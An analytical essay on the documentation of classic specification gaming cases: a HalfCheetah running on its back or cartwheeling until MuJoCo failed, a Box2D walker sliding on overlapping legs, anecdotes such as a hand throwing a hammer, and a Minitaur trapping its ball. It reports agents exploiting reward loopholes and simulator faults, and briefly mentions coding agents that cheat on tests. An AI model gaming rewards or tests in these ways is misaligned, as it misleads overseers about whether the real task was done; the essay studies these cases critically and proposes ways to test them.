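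Plappert and colleagues improved the exploration without changing the reward, and the cheetah switched from running on its back to a behavior that scored higher. If running on its back had been the best available answer to a bad reward, better exploration should have led to more of it. This is further evidence for Irpan's interpretation and makes it the more likely one, but it doesn't prove that the cheetah in his clip could also have scored higher another way, because he gives no score for that cheetah and used a different algorithm.

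The reward had no posture term, which made the gait possible, but that probably isn't why training got stuck on it. With a penalty for lying down, the cheetah might have run properly or got stuck in another poor gait, such as falling forward and shuffling.

The answer could be different for another body. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) first trained the one-legged Hopper and the Walker without a task reward. Existing methods then trained them on a reward for forward speed alone, and the bodies scooted along instead of running upright. The paper's own method kept its original training objective alongside the speed reward, and the bodies ran upright at a speed comparable to the fastest scooting. Better exploration wouldn't necessarily eliminate this kind of scooting, because running upright would earn little or no extra speed reward.

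Irpan discussed real loopholes earlier in the post. One came from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, who trained a robot arm to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. They rewarded the initial lift by the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm sometimes learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Krcah's pole-vaulters used much the same trick, flipping over to raise the block that had started lowest. Irpan used Popov's robot as an example of the difficulty of designing rewards, and the cheetah as an example of local optima that are hard to escape "even given a good reward".

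### Three stories Irpan had not seen

Irpan also passes on three anecdotes about badly designed rewards that he had heard from other researchers:

- A coworker was training an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent went out of bounds, with no penalty for doing so. The agent learned to leave quickly.
- A friend was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The point's position was defined relative to the table, and nothing held the table in place. The arm hit the table so hard that it fell over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm.
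- A researcher described in a talk how a simulated hand was meant to hammer in a nail, with a reward for how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail. After the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

If the details are right, all three are reward loopholes. For example, an agent in the room might lose one point per second and gain ten for reaching a goal 50 seconds away. Success would score −40, and leaving immediately would score about zero. More exploration would not fix this, because leaving is the best policy under that reward. In HalfCheetah, the agent has no such way to leave.

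Irpan calls these stories "secondhand accounts" and says he hasn't seen videos of any of them, though none sounds implausible to him given his own experience. They therefore get the lowest traceability grade, while a clip in the same post gets a higher one. The hammer story should be the easiest to trace, because the talk had an audience and perhaps slides.

In June 2018, four months after publication, Irpan added a note at the top of the post asking readers to cite the paper an example came from, not the post. Readers can do this for the red block. But he names no paper for the cheetah, so his post is the earliest citable source for it. The three anecdotes can be traced only to people he doesn't name.

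*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of more careful sourcing. It collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, because such stories mostly circulate informally. The scientists involved give new first-hand accounts in 16 of them. The others come from public interviews and publications, and in some cases the collectors contacted the people concerned to clarify details. The paper lists the source of each anecdote. If Irpan's coworker, friend and speaker had written down their own stories in this way, the stories would count as recollected, or better if they still had their code.

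### What one clip says about frequency

Researchers share clips like Irpan's because they are funny, but don't post the ordinary runs alongside them, so it is very hard to judge how often strange gaits occur.

Suppose that 5% of runs end with the cheetah on its back. In 20 independent runs, the probability that none of them does is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The researcher therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one clip worth posting. In general, if a fraction $p$ of runs produces the gait, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$:

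| Share of runs with the gait | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 25% | 76% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

A clip's value as evidence of how often HalfCheetah runs on its back depends on how its owner chose it. If somebody decides in advance to post a single run, whatever happens, the clip is ten times as likely to show an upside-down cheetah when the true rate is 50% as when it is 5%, so a viewer learns a lot. If somebody does 100 runs and posts the funniest, the clip will almost certainly show one at either rate, and a viewer learns practically nothing about which rate is right. Irpan doesn't say in his post which case is closer to his.

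He probably had many failed runs to choose from. After fixing his bugs, he tried ten runs on Pendulum, a much simpler balancing task, changing only the seed. Three failed, and he wrote that a 30% failure rate "counts as working". At that rate, 20 runs would produce six failures on average.

Selection also happens across researchers. If 100 people each do 20 runs and only one run in a thousand ends upside down, the chance that at least one person gets such a run is about 86%. Several independent clips would show that the gait is real, but not that it is common, because there could be a very large number of unseen runs without it.

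The calculation assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to go wrong. A bug or a poor setting shared by every run would break that assumption and could make the cheetah run on its back in all 20. The rate also depends on the algorithm. Plappert and colleagues describe back-running as the usual result of the other exploration methods they tried, which suggests a rate far above 5% in their set-up. By contrast, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* reports that, when its random search method was tested with 100 seeds, results depended least on the seed in HalfCheetah-v1.

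Published results don't fill the gap, partly because they are also selective. In *GEP-PG*, each algorithm had 20 runs on HalfCheetah, but the preferred measure was the score of the best policy found at any point in a run. A cheetah that ran well for a while and ended up on its back would be recorded as a good runner. Videos can be just as limited. The videos for *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cover every algorithm and task in the study, not just the funny results, but they come from only one run of the experiments. The gait the researchers singled out was a forward lean, in cheetahs trained under more varied conditions.

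A proper estimate would require fixing the algorithm and software versions, training with seeds chosen in advance, and recording which way up each cheetah finished. If none of 100 cheetahs ended on its back, the true rate would probably be below 3%, since a 3% rate would produce no such cases only about one time in twenty.

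## The walker that hooked its legs together

In April 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a blog post by Krakovna and colleagues that included a short animation of a simulated robot. They wrote that the robot was supposed to learn to walk but "figured out how to hook its legs together and slide along the ground". They used it as their example of an agent exploiting simulator bugs.

The robot was a hobbyist's, not DeepMind's. The caption credits *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 YouTube video by Code Bullet, the name he or she uses to publish videos about programming. That video is the earliest known source. The clip is good evidence that a figure slid along the ground on folded legs, but much weaker evidence that a physics bug was responsible.

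### What the clip documents

The blog post comes with a text description of the animation. A simple human figure made of blocks starts upright, its legs fold into a W underneath it, and it slides across the screen on its side.

More detail comes from the crowd-sourced list of specification gaming examples. In a public copy titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, the entry is called "Evolved creatures - self-intersection", and it links to a point 8 minutes and 6 seconds into Code Bullet's video. According to the entry, the creatures exploited a quirk in the Box2D engine by clipping one leg into another, and "phantom forces" then slid them along the ground. (Clipping is a gamers' word for passing through something that ought to be solid.)

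The gait counts as documented, because its creator filmed it at the time. The origin of the explanation is less certain. The entry names Code Bullet as the author of the work but credits Peter Cherepanov, presumably the person who submitted the entry, as the source. Another entry based on a hobbyist's video describes a creature that was supposed to stick to the ceiling but instead used a physics bug to snap out of bounds. That entry, by contrast, credits Jesús Higueras as both author and source, so its diagnosis probably comes from the person who wrote the program.

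It is also unclear who wrote the phrase "phantom forces". Several entries in the list put their descriptions in quotation marks, but the walker's entry does not, so the wording may be Cherepanov's summary. Based on the list alone, the explanation is second-hand. If Code Bullet gives the same diagnosis in the video, it comes from somebody who could inspect the program and deserves the same grade as the gait.

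### Evolution or reinforcement learning

Krakovna and colleagues don't name the walker's learning method. A reader would naturally assume it was reinforcement learning, because the blog post is mostly about that.

The available hints suggest that the walker came from an evolutionary algorithm. The clearest is the title of its list entry, which begins with "Evolved creatures". Six other entries begin the same way, including the three about Sims's animals, and all six involve evolution of some kind. But whoever filed the walker there may have done so only because it looked like the other creatures, without checking whether it had evolved.

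Another hint comes from GitHub, a code-sharing site where Code Bullet promises to upload the source code for all the channel's videos. One project there, SnakeFusion, trained five snakes with neural networks and a genetic algorithm, which is a type of evolutionary algorithm. This shows that Code Bullet knew how to evolve a controller, but it doesn't show that the walker's controller was evolved.

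Weaker evidence comes from a forum for a game in which players build creatures and let them evolve. A player suggested a vertical laser that would follow each creature, to make it faster and stop it from going backwards. The game's developer, Keiwan (2018), in *Suggestions & Ideas*, declined to "just copy Code Bullet's ideas". Code Bullet had evidently used a similar laser, but Keiwan doesn't name the video in the reply.

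Together, these make evolution the better guess. That would make the gait less surprising, because an evolutionary run has thousands of creatures and only one has to slide by accident.

The reward is similarly uncertain. Another version of the list gives the intended goal as walking speed and the misspecified goal as velocity in a physics simulator. This is plausible for a walking task, but the compilers may have reconstructed it. The entry also omits the most important details, such as how long each test lasted and whether a fall ended it.

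Suppose the score is the distance covered in 30 seconds and a fall ends the test. A clumsy early walker might fall after one metre, while a creature that slides at 0.1 metres per second covers three metres, so selection favours sliding. A competent walker moving at one metre per second would cover 30 metres, but once the population consists of sliders, it may never produce one. Sliding would then be a local optimum, whether or not a physics error helped to power it.

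### How overlapping legs could move a body

Two legs can overlap in a simulation if one moves too far in a single time step, or if a strong motor forces them together faster than the engine can separate them. The engine then pushes them apart, and this push is the most natural reading of "phantom forces".

The corrective push doesn't yet explain the sliding. Equal and opposite pushes between two legs cancel out, as they should have for Sims's jumpers. Cheney's soft robots differed because the floor pushed them. If the walker's engine pushed both legs equally, the push could move the body along only with help from friction against the ground.

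Engines commonly correct an overlap in one of two ways. The first is to give the parts some extra speed away from each other:

$$v = \frac{\beta\, d}{h}$$

Here $d$ is the depth of the overlap, $h$ is the length of the time step, and $\beta$ is the fraction of the overlap that the engine tries to remove in one step. With an overlap of 1 centimetre, 60 steps per second and $\beta = 0.2$, the legs separate at 0.12 metres per second. If the overlap is 5 centimetres, they separate at 0.6 metres per second, with 25 times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

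If the hip joints then force the legs back into each other, the kick repeats. The creature in effect has an extra motor, and may not have to supply all of the motor's energy itself. The motor can drive the creature forward if the foot presses hard on the ground as it kicks backwards and only lightly as it returns.

The second way is to move the parts directly to new positions without giving them any speed. The versions of Box2D in common use in 2019 mainly did this for contacts. As a side effect, the ground doesn't resist a foot moved this way, because friction in these engines acts against sliding speed and the move gives the foot none.

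A made-up walker shows how this could produce a slide. It has a mass of 10 kilograms, including a 1-kilogram leg that rests on the ground and overlaps the other leg. For simplicity, everything except this leg moves as one piece.

1. The engine corrects the overlap by shifting the leg 1 centimetre forwards and the rest of the body 0.11 centimetres backwards. The centre of mass stays where it was.
2. The hip motor pulls the leg back to its old position relative to the body, which restores the overlap. This time the foot grips the ground, so the leg stays put and the rest of the body moves 1.11 centimetres forwards.
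3. Every part of the walker is now 1 centimetre further on, in the same pose as before.

At ten cycles per second, the walker travels at 10 centimetres per second. A viewer would see it glide along the ground with its legs folded and trembling slightly. A real walker would have to lift or drag its leg forwards before each pull, but here the engine moves the leg for it.

This shows that a Box2D creature could plausibly slide in the way the list describes, but not that Code Bullet's did. Whether it did depends on settings that neither the list entry nor the blog post gives: the Box2D version, the time step, the motor strength, and above all whether the legs could collide with each other.

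That last setting is awkward for any two-dimensional walker. It has no left and right sides, so one leg can get past the other only by going through it. Designers therefore often switch off collisions between the legs. In BipedalWalker, Gym's own two-legged Box2D task, the legs collide only with the ground.

If Code Bullet did the same, the legs could overlap without the engine pushing them apart. The "clipping" would then be part of every normal stride, and any phantom force would have to come from something else, such as a joint bent against its limit. If Code Bullet left the collisions on, the legs blocked each other and the figure couldn't take ordinary alternating steps. It could still hop or shuffle, but sliding might have been close to the best gait available.

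The slide may be possible without a bug. Small toys made from a brush head and a vibrating motor skitter across a table because the bristles grip in one direction and slip in the other. With correct physics, a block figure lying on folded legs could move in much the same way by shaking them. The gait would then be a reward loophole, since the score rewarded forward movement without requiring steps.

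### How to test the explanation

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the walker, and its code doesn't appear to be public. But testing the proposed mechanism requires neither the original program nor any learning. For cases where a policy discovers impossible behaviour and the simulator is under suspicion, a table of common faults in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests asking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour. A scripted policy is a fixed sequence of motor commands written by hand.

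For the walker, someone could build a block figure in Box2D, fold its legs into a W and make the hip motors repeat a short cycle. If it slides, a few changes would help to show why:

- Switching off collisions between the legs should stop a slide that depends on the engine pushing them apart. A slide that depends only on shaking and friction should continue.
- Shortening the time step should noticeably change a slide that depends on corrections, and should matter less to one that uses ordinary friction.
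- Removing friction from the ground should leave the centre of mass where it is, however much the legs shake. If the body still accelerates sideways, the engine is creating momentum, which would be a more serious error than either kind of correction above.

A programmer who knows Box2D could probably do this in a day. If the slide appeared, it would show that the engine can produce one under the chosen settings. To connect that result to the clip, the programmer would also need Code Bullet's settings, or at least a figure that moves very much like the one in the clip. Failure to produce the slide would be weaker evidence, because the effect might appear only with stronger motors or deeper overlaps.

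### From clipping to hooking to locking

The list, the blog post and *Games by spec* are the three known accounts that describe the gait in words. *Games by spec* is an online copy of the post, in odd English that looks like machine translation. In it, the robot "came up with the idea" of locking its legs together.

| Account | What moved | What the legs did | Stated cause | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
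| *Specification Gaming Examples* | creatures | one clipped into another | a quirk in Box2D that produced phantom forces | Code Bullet and the video's title |
| Krakovna and colleagues | a simulated robot | hooked together | simulator bugs | Code Bullet and the video's title |
| *Games by spec* | a simulated robot | locked together | simulator bugs | the video's title only |

The verbs suggest different physics. Legs that clip into each other occupy the same space, which solid objects can't do. Legs that hook together are only tangled, and a real robot could slide down a ramp that way. Legs that lock together have presumably stopped moving relative to each other, and two legs that never move can't push a body along level ground. Someone trying to recreate the gait from the third account might start by fixing the legs rigidly in place, which would remove the movement that both mechanisms above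 depend on.

"Simulated robot" is accurate, but it might make readers think of a model of a real laboratory robot. The description of the animation, which shows a simple figure made of blocks, gives a better idea of what Code Bullet built.

The wording may not have changed in the order the table shows. The surviving copy of the list is later than the blog post, since it links to the post and contains an entry for a 2021 paper. But Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had already collected around 60 examples, partly from existing lists and partly from contributions. The walker was probably among them, and the mention of Box2D and clipping may well be older than "hook", though someone could have edited the entry afterwards.

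The three accounts preserve the credit for the walker better than its mechanism. Two name Code Bullet, and the third gives the video's title, which is enough to find it. None credits DeepMind with the experiment. None explicitly calls the walker a product of reinforcement learning, although two mention it in a discussion of reinforcement learning and only the list's title points to evolution. Three accounts, one of them derived from another, are too few to show reliably how news reports or lectures treat the story.

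Other writers cite the collection without discussing the walker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it a widely used catalogue with dozens of real cases from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning (RL). *SpecBench* (2026), a paper about coding agents that cheat on tests, credits Krakovna and colleagues with cataloguing cases "across RL and program synthesis". Both summaries are fair, but neither mentions evolutionary algorithms, which account for more than a dozen of the list's entries. A reader who knows the walker only as one item in such a catalogue has little reason to suspect that it may have come from an evolutionary algorithm.

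Credit can also shift from the original paper to the blog post that cites it. The explainer *What is specification gaming?* describes a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball and refers readers to DeepMind's post, which credits the example to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The reference isn't wrong, but readers have to follow the post's own citation to find the experiment.

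### What DeepMind's argument needs from the clip

Krakovna and colleagues anticipated that readers might find the walker funny but irrelevant, since the real world has no simulator bugs. They replied that the problem is the designer's false assumption about the physics, not the bug. The designer of a system that manages real traffic could likewise assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. Designers often make such assumptions unintentionally, because the relevant details never occur to them.

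The walker illustrates this well if the list's explanation is right. If its legs were allowed to overlap and it moved by ordinary friction, the false assumption was about the reward instead, because the designer assumed that a creature that moves forward must be walking. The gait would still be specification gaming by their definition, but not an example of a simulator bug. The general argument would still hold, because Cheney's vibrating robots also support it, and the people who built that experiment diagnosed the cause in more detail.

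The distinction matters more in the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, which Krakovna co-wrote, because it has one section for behaviour that games a training signal and another for behaviour that breaks the intended constraints of the training environment. The walker would belong in the second section on the list's account and in the first on the friction account. The collection also sets researchers' own words as block quotations, so readers can tell a witness's statement from an editor's summary. A sentence or two quoted from Code Bullet would do more to settle the cause of the walker's behaviour than any of the three verbs.

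## The HalfCheetah run that broke the simulator

The people who ran the experiment behind another well-known clip recorded a cause at the time. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that some HalfCheetah agents cartwheeled instead of running. A few went so fast that the simulator stopped with an "overflow error". The paper appeared at AISTATS, a peer-reviewed conference, and is mostly about tuning a learning algorithm.

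The cartwheeling and the failure are well documented, but it is less certain that the error was an overflow or that the cheetah gained any speed from faulty physics.

### A model, a planner and an outer search

Zhang and colleagues used PETS, a method that their co-author Kurtland Chua had published with others in 2018. PETS has no policy network that turns sensations directly into torques. It learns to predict how the body will move, and chooses torques by planning ahead:

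1. The cheetah moves at random for one attempt of 1,000 actions, and the program records what happens.
2. Several neural networks learn from the record to predict the body's next state from its current state and the torques.
3. Before each action, a planner makes up about 500 sequences of torques, each 30 actions long. It uses the networks to predict the reward each sequence would earn, keeps the best tenth, makes up new sequences similar to those, and repeats this five times.
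4. The cheetah carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again from wherever the body ends up.
5. After each attempt, the networks train again on all the data so far. A full run has 300 attempts.

The numbers in the third step are the hand-tuned defaults. They require at least 75,000 predictions per action, or more than 22 billion in a full run.

The planner uses its networks' predictions only to choose actions. MuJoCo computes the score, so an impossible plan that the networks predicted would do well would not raise the score unless it also worked in MuJoCo.

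Zhang and colleagues used the outer search to look for better settings than the defaults. They usually tuned either the network training settings, such as the learning rate, or the planner settings, such as how far ahead it plans. They compared several search methods, giving each search on HalfCheetah a budget of about 12,000 attempts. One method, random search, tried 40 combinations of settings and kept each one fixed for a whole run.

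Population based training changes the settings during the run. It trains many agents at once, and every five attempts it replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Each copy inherits the networks, settings and recorded data, and then has its settings changed slightly. A high-scoring gait that one agent finds by chance can therefore spread to others.

### How fast the cheetah went

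Zhang and colleagues expected the agents to learn to move right, then walk, then run. Some instead learned to roll in a continuous cartwheel. The table compares their scores with the 4,800-point threshold that the Farama Foundation's *simple v0* page gives for HalfCheetah-v5. The speeds assume the usual reward and effort penalty.

| | Score over 1,000 actions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for HalfCheetah-v5 | 4,800 | about 5 m/s |
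| Most agents from two of the searches over planner settings | about 10,000 | about 10 m/s |
| Best five agents when population based training tuned the networks' settings | about 50,000 | about 50 m/s |

Fifty metres per second is 180 kilometres per hour, far above the top speed of a real cheetah.

The paper doesn't report how many agents cartwheeled or crashed. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting a learning curve once a third of the population had stopped training because of the error, which would be at least 14 agents in a population of 40. But these may not be 14 separate discoveries, because population based training copies agents that rank near the top. If a cartwheeler and its copies always rank near the top and each gains about one copy per round, there could be 16 cartwheelers after four rounds (20 attempts).

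Better evidence comes from later in the experiment, when Zhang and colleagues trained new agents with the best settings from each search, using five seeds. The simulator failed again in some of these evaluations, so the failure was not a one-off. But all the evidence still comes from one team and one set of code.

One variant of population based training could return to earlier, better versions of an agent when performance dropped. When it tuned the planner, its whole population reliably learned to run fast, but none learned to roll. Zhang and colleagues explain that the variant replaced agents that stumbled or fell, and that falling was a necessary step from running to the cartwheel. Running was the local optimum here, unlike for the HalfCheetah that got stuck on its back.

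### Why the reward pays for speed, and why speed breaks things

HalfCheetah's reward for forward speed has no upper limit. At 50 metres per second, the penalty for full effort on all six motors is about 1% of that reward. The reward doesn't depend on posture, so a cheetah that cartwheels or runs on its back is exploiting a loophole in the reward, even if the physics is perfect.

The physics is unlikely to stay accurate at such speeds. MuJoCo advances HalfCheetah in steps of 0.01 seconds, five to an action. If the cartwheeling body is roughly a wheel with a radius of half a metre, it turns about 11° per step at 10 metres per second, and a foot one step from the bottom of its swing is 1 centimetre above the ground. At 50 metres per second it turns 57° per step, and the same foot is 23 centimetres above the ground. If the body is also bouncing slightly, the foot can be well clear of the ground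 at one step and several centimetres inside it at the next. The engine may then push the foot out too hard, as with the stamping biped, and the next foot may go in even deeper.

Fast joints cause trouble even without any contact. When someone whirls a weight on a string, doubling the speed quadruples the pull. Linked limbs tug on each other in a similar way. In a real body these tugs keep changing direction as the limbs turn, so they don't create energy. A fixed-step engine calculates the tug at one moment and applies it for the whole step:

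$$\omega_{n+1} = \omega_n + h\,k\,\omega_n^2$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed of a joint in radians per second, $h$ is the time step, and $k$ depends on the shape and pose of the body. With $h = 0.01$ and a made-up $k$ of 0.5, the change in one step looks like this:

| Joint speed | Turn during one step | Speed added in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rad/s | 6° | 5% |
| 100 rad/s | 57° | 50% |
| 1,000 rad/s | 573°, or more than one and a half turns | 500% |

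At 10 radians per second, the tug hardly changes direction within a step, so the error is small. At 1,000, the tug should reverse several times within a step, but the engine applies it in one direction throughout. If that keeps happening, the calculated speed goes from 1,000 to 6,000, then 186,000, then 173 million. On the ninth step, less than a tenth of a second after the start, it passes about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, the largest number the usual 64-bit format can hold, which is a numerical overflow in the strict sense.

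By default, MuJoCo uses the variant of Euler's method that avoids the steady energy gain in the spring example for Sims's swimmers. But it still calculates the tug from the old pose, so it can't prevent this error. Other engines have the same weakness. DART's *simulation stability* page, for example, lists overly long time steps and violent contacts among the common reasons velocities go to infinity.

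### Was it an overflow?

Zhang and colleagues describe the failure in several ways. In the main text, the simulator "breaks with an overflow error". In one caption, a bug in MuJoCo causes numerical overflow. In another, a bug in the HalfCheetah environment lets the forward speed go "up to infinity". The environment is the task that runs on the MuJoCo engine, so the two captions place the bug in different software. On their conference poster, they wrote only that they "manage to break the simulation in HalfCheetah".

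They don't reproduce an error message or give the joint speeds just before a crash. Their evidence shows that the simulation failed numerically in very fast runs, but not that a number became too large for its format.

There is some reason to doubt that an overflow occurred. According to the MuJoCo documentation, the engine checks positions, speeds and accelerations at every step and resets the simulation if any of them is invalid or too large. In the example above, a limit of ten billion would have triggered a reset on the joint's fourth step, long before a true overflow. The engine also issues a warning, which Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces as "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC". ("NaN" means "not a number", "Inf" means infinity, and QACC holds the accelerations.) Because the same warning covers both infinite and merely huge values, a researcher who saw it could reasonably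 call it an overflow error even if nothing had overflowed, especially in a paper about something else.

The overflow could also have happened in the learning code. Neural networks often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which overflow at about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a few absurd states in the training data might be enough to exceed that limit.

"Bug" may also be the wrong word. Sims's jumpers reportedly exploited a mistake in collision code, which a programmer could correct. MuJoCo could fail even if its code had no mistakes, because a step of 0.01 seconds is too long to simulate well a body that turns 57° between updates.

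The cheetah probably gained no reward from the crash itself. HalfCheetah's reward depends on how far the body moves during each action. A cheetah that runs at 50 metres per second for 20 seconds ends up 1,000 metres from the start and earns about 20,000 points. If the engine then reset it to the start in the middle of an action, the task code would measure a backward move of 1,000 metres in 0.05 seconds and give it a reward of −20,000. If the program stopped instead, the agent would get no further reward.

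A simulator exploit would have to come earlier, while the cheetah was still rolling. Contact errors at that speed could slow the body or drive it forward, but the planner and the outer search both select the highest-scoring movements, including those where the errors help. The cartwheel therefore probably began as a reward loophole and became a simulator exploit as it sped up. Zhang and colleagues go further, claiming that a bug allowed the speed to grow without limit, but they don't compare the cartwheel with the same movement in a more accurate simulation.

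### From the paper to the list

The crowd-sourced list *Specification Gaming Examples* has the case under "Half Cheetah spinning". According to the entry, the algorithm exploits a "maximum forward velocity" reward, "resulting in overflow error and visual hilarity". The entry cites the paper as the original source, links to a video, and credits a Twitter post by Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's eight authors.

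Zhang and colleagues use the same two words for the overflow diagnosis, so the list's compilers didn't make it up. Whoever wrote the entry could have taken the words from the paper or from Lambert. The entry also quotes the phrase "maximum forward velocity", which isn't in the paper and may come from Lambert's post. The entry leaves out that only some of the tuned agents cartwheeled, and that only some of those crashed.

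Lambert's newsletter articles contain less about the failure than the list does. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes how the Twitter thread went viral and was added to the list, and calls the cartwheel "quite a flashy solution". The article treats simulator exploitation as a warning about deploying reinforcement learning in the real world, but gives no numerical diagnosis. It also includes a reply from another researcher who had "conflicting feelings about AIs breaking their simulations", so at least one reader thought the broken simulation was the point of the thread.

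Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a later article about a language model, doesn't mention that the simulator broke. In it, Lambert recalls a "cartwheeling half-cheetah maximizing its forward velocity" that was supposed to learn to run. He gives it as an example of over-optimization, where the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from. The run was partly a reward loophole, which is how someone who read only this article would see it, and partly a software fault, which is probably how someone who read only the list would see it.

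### Could someone repeat it today?

The code is public. In the accompanying notes, Zhang says readers should be able to reproduce the paper's results, but warns that the code isn't fully cleaned up and may contain issues. The release includes a file listing the required libraries, a script for evaluating settings, and a few of the schedules that the searches found. These schedules list the settings to use at each stage of training, but a reader who wants to see the cartwheel still has to train an agent.

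The task version is only partly clear. The charts are labeled "HalfCheetah-v3", but the paper doesn't specify a MuJoCo release, and its appendix lists 18 observations for the cheetah where the standard task has 17. The extra one could be the horizontal position, which version 3 can optionally include, or the code may use its own modified copy of the task. Anyone who relies on the label and loads the standard version 3 might therefore be running a slightly different task.

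Version 3 also depends on an old interface to MuJoCo. The simplest way to run it is probably to rebuild the whole 2021 set-up from the library file, although old graphics drivers and machine learning libraries could make that slow. The gait counts as re-runnable if the file specifies the exact versions that matter. Otherwise it counts as documented, by a video and by the people who trained the agents.

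Zhang and colleagues found that the changing schedules from population based training didn't transfer even to new runs on the same task. In their HalfCheetah evaluations, fixed settings from random search and Hyperband, a method that drops weak candidates early, did better. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) also found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. A sensible attempt would therefore use the fixed settings and several new seeds. Anyone who reran population based training would have to copy the recorded data along with the networks, because leaving it out cut the best agents' scores by 75% when the search tuned the networks' settings.

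A repeat on the current version 5 could test whether the cartwheel needs faulty physics, though it could not confirm exactly what happened in 2021. Version 5 lets users supply their own body file and choose the number of engine steps per action. Someone could train a cheetah to cartwheel at the standard time step of 0.01 seconds, then cut the step to 0.002 and take 25 steps per action instead of 5. The cheetah would still choose an action every 0.05 seconds, but the engine would compute its foot contacts five times as often. If it kept rolling at 50 metres per second after some retraining, the loophole in the reward would be enough to explain the score. If it could no longer go much faster than running speed, most of its extra speed must have come from errors in the simulation.

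To settle the overflow question, the experimenter would also need a record of the simulation just before a crash. Current tools can save one automatically. For example, mjlab's *NaN Guard* can keep the 100 most recent simulator states and write them to disk when an invalid or infinite number first appears. The file would show which joint's values diverged, how fast the joint was turning, and whether a foot was inside the floor.

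## The Minitaur robot that trapped its ball

Unlike the team behind the cartwheeling cheetah, David Ha, a researcher at Google, released saved policies as well as code for two projects that produced exploit gaits. In one, a robot trapped the ball it was supposed to balance, and in the other, a walker grew enormous legs and fell over. But the saved policies he describes are for the robots that behaved as intended, so seeing the exploit gaits again is harder than it first appears.

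### First a duck, then a ball

The Minitaur is a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. PyBullet, the Python version of the Bullet engine, includes a simulated copy. Ha (2017) explains in the blog post *Evolving Stable Strategies* that a policy trained in a perfect simulation usually fails on the real robot. He hoped that harder tasks would produce steadier gaits.

Erwin Coumans, who created Bullet, had already tried putting a toy duck on the Minitaur's back. Ha trained the robot with the duck and found the task fairly easy, because the duck has a flat bottom. He then replaced the duck with a ball. In a clip Ha captioned "Learning to cheat", the robot lets the ball slide into what he calls "a hole made for its legs" and carries it there as it crosses the floor.

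### Why trapping the ball paid

Coumans posted his code for the duck task on 29 October 2017, as *minitaur gym environment with bunny on its back* (the code loads a duck). Ha writes that he took one of Coumans's examples, and he created his own repository on the same day, so this file was probably his starting point. Its reward for each action is

$$r = \Delta x - 0.005\,\lvert \tau \cdot \omega \rvert\, h$$

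where $\Delta x$ is how far forward the robot's body has moved in metres, $\tau$ and $\omega$ are the torques and speeds of its eight motors, and $h$ is the time step of 0.002 seconds. The second term is a charge for energy, and a small one. One metre of progress pays for 200 joules. Because each action lasts five time steps and the code charges for only one of them, the robot can really spend about 1,000 joules per metre before it loses points.

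By default, an attempt ends if the duck touches the ground, if the robot tilts by more than about 32°, or if the robot's body sinks below 0.13 metres. Nothing checks that the duck is still on the robot's back. If Ha kept this rule for the ball, a ball stuck in the robot's frame counted as carried as long as it stayed off the ground.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. They assume attempts of ten seconds and ignore the energy charge:

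| What the robot does | Speed | When the ball touches the ground | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks normally and loses the ball | 0.5 m/s | after 1 second | 0.5 |
| Traps the ball and wriggles | 0.1 m/s | never | 1.0 |
| Walks and balances the ball | 0.5 m/s | never | 5.0 |

The trick is a reward loophole, and nothing in Ha's account suggests faulty physics. In this example it is also a local optimum, since a robot that could balance the ball would score five times as much. Ha gives no scores for the ball task, so it isn't clear whether the trick was a local optimum for his robot.

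### The optimizer and the fix

Ha used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an evolutionary algorithm that works on all the weights of the policy network at once:

1. It keeps an average set of weights and a description of how to vary them.
2. It draws a population of candidates at random around the average.
3. Each candidate controls the robot for a whole attempt and gets a total score.
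4. The average moves towards the best candidates, and the next population varies more in the directions that led to them.

The algorithm uses only the total reward, so a candidate that accidentally traps the ball and then shuffles forward scores higher than one that walks well for a second before the ball rolls off.

Ha fixed the problem by making the ball smaller. He doesn't say why this worked, but a small enough ball would presumably fall through the hole and end the attempt. CMA-ES then found a policy that walked while balancing the ball, and the same policy could carry the duck.

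The successful policy was stochastic, meaning that some of the network's parameters were drawn at random each time it chose an action. Ha doesn't say whether the cheating policy was stochastic too. If it wasn't, he changed both the ball's size and the type of policy, and the randomness may have helped the robot learn to balance. Using a smaller ball also didn't change the reward rule, so trapping the ball in another gap in the frame, if one were the right size, would have earned as much reward.

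### Replaying it today

Ha's code is in a public repository called estool. Its README, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists the software versions he last tested and gives a command for replaying a saved duck policy, but none for the ball. The ball task does exist, since `env.py`, the file that starts each task, loads it from `minitaur_ball.py`.

Someone who wanted to see the trick again would have to do roughly the following:

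1. Install Python 3.6. The README asks only for Python 3, but its version of NumPy is older than Python 3.7. On a current computer, the easiest way is probably a container that keeps the old software separate.
2. Install NumPy 1.13.3, Gym 0.9.4, PyBullet 1.6.3, cma 2.2.0 (the CMA-ES library) and version 2 of mpi4py, which spreads training over several processors.
3. Download estool and run the duck command. If the Minitaur walks off with a duck on its back, the installation works.
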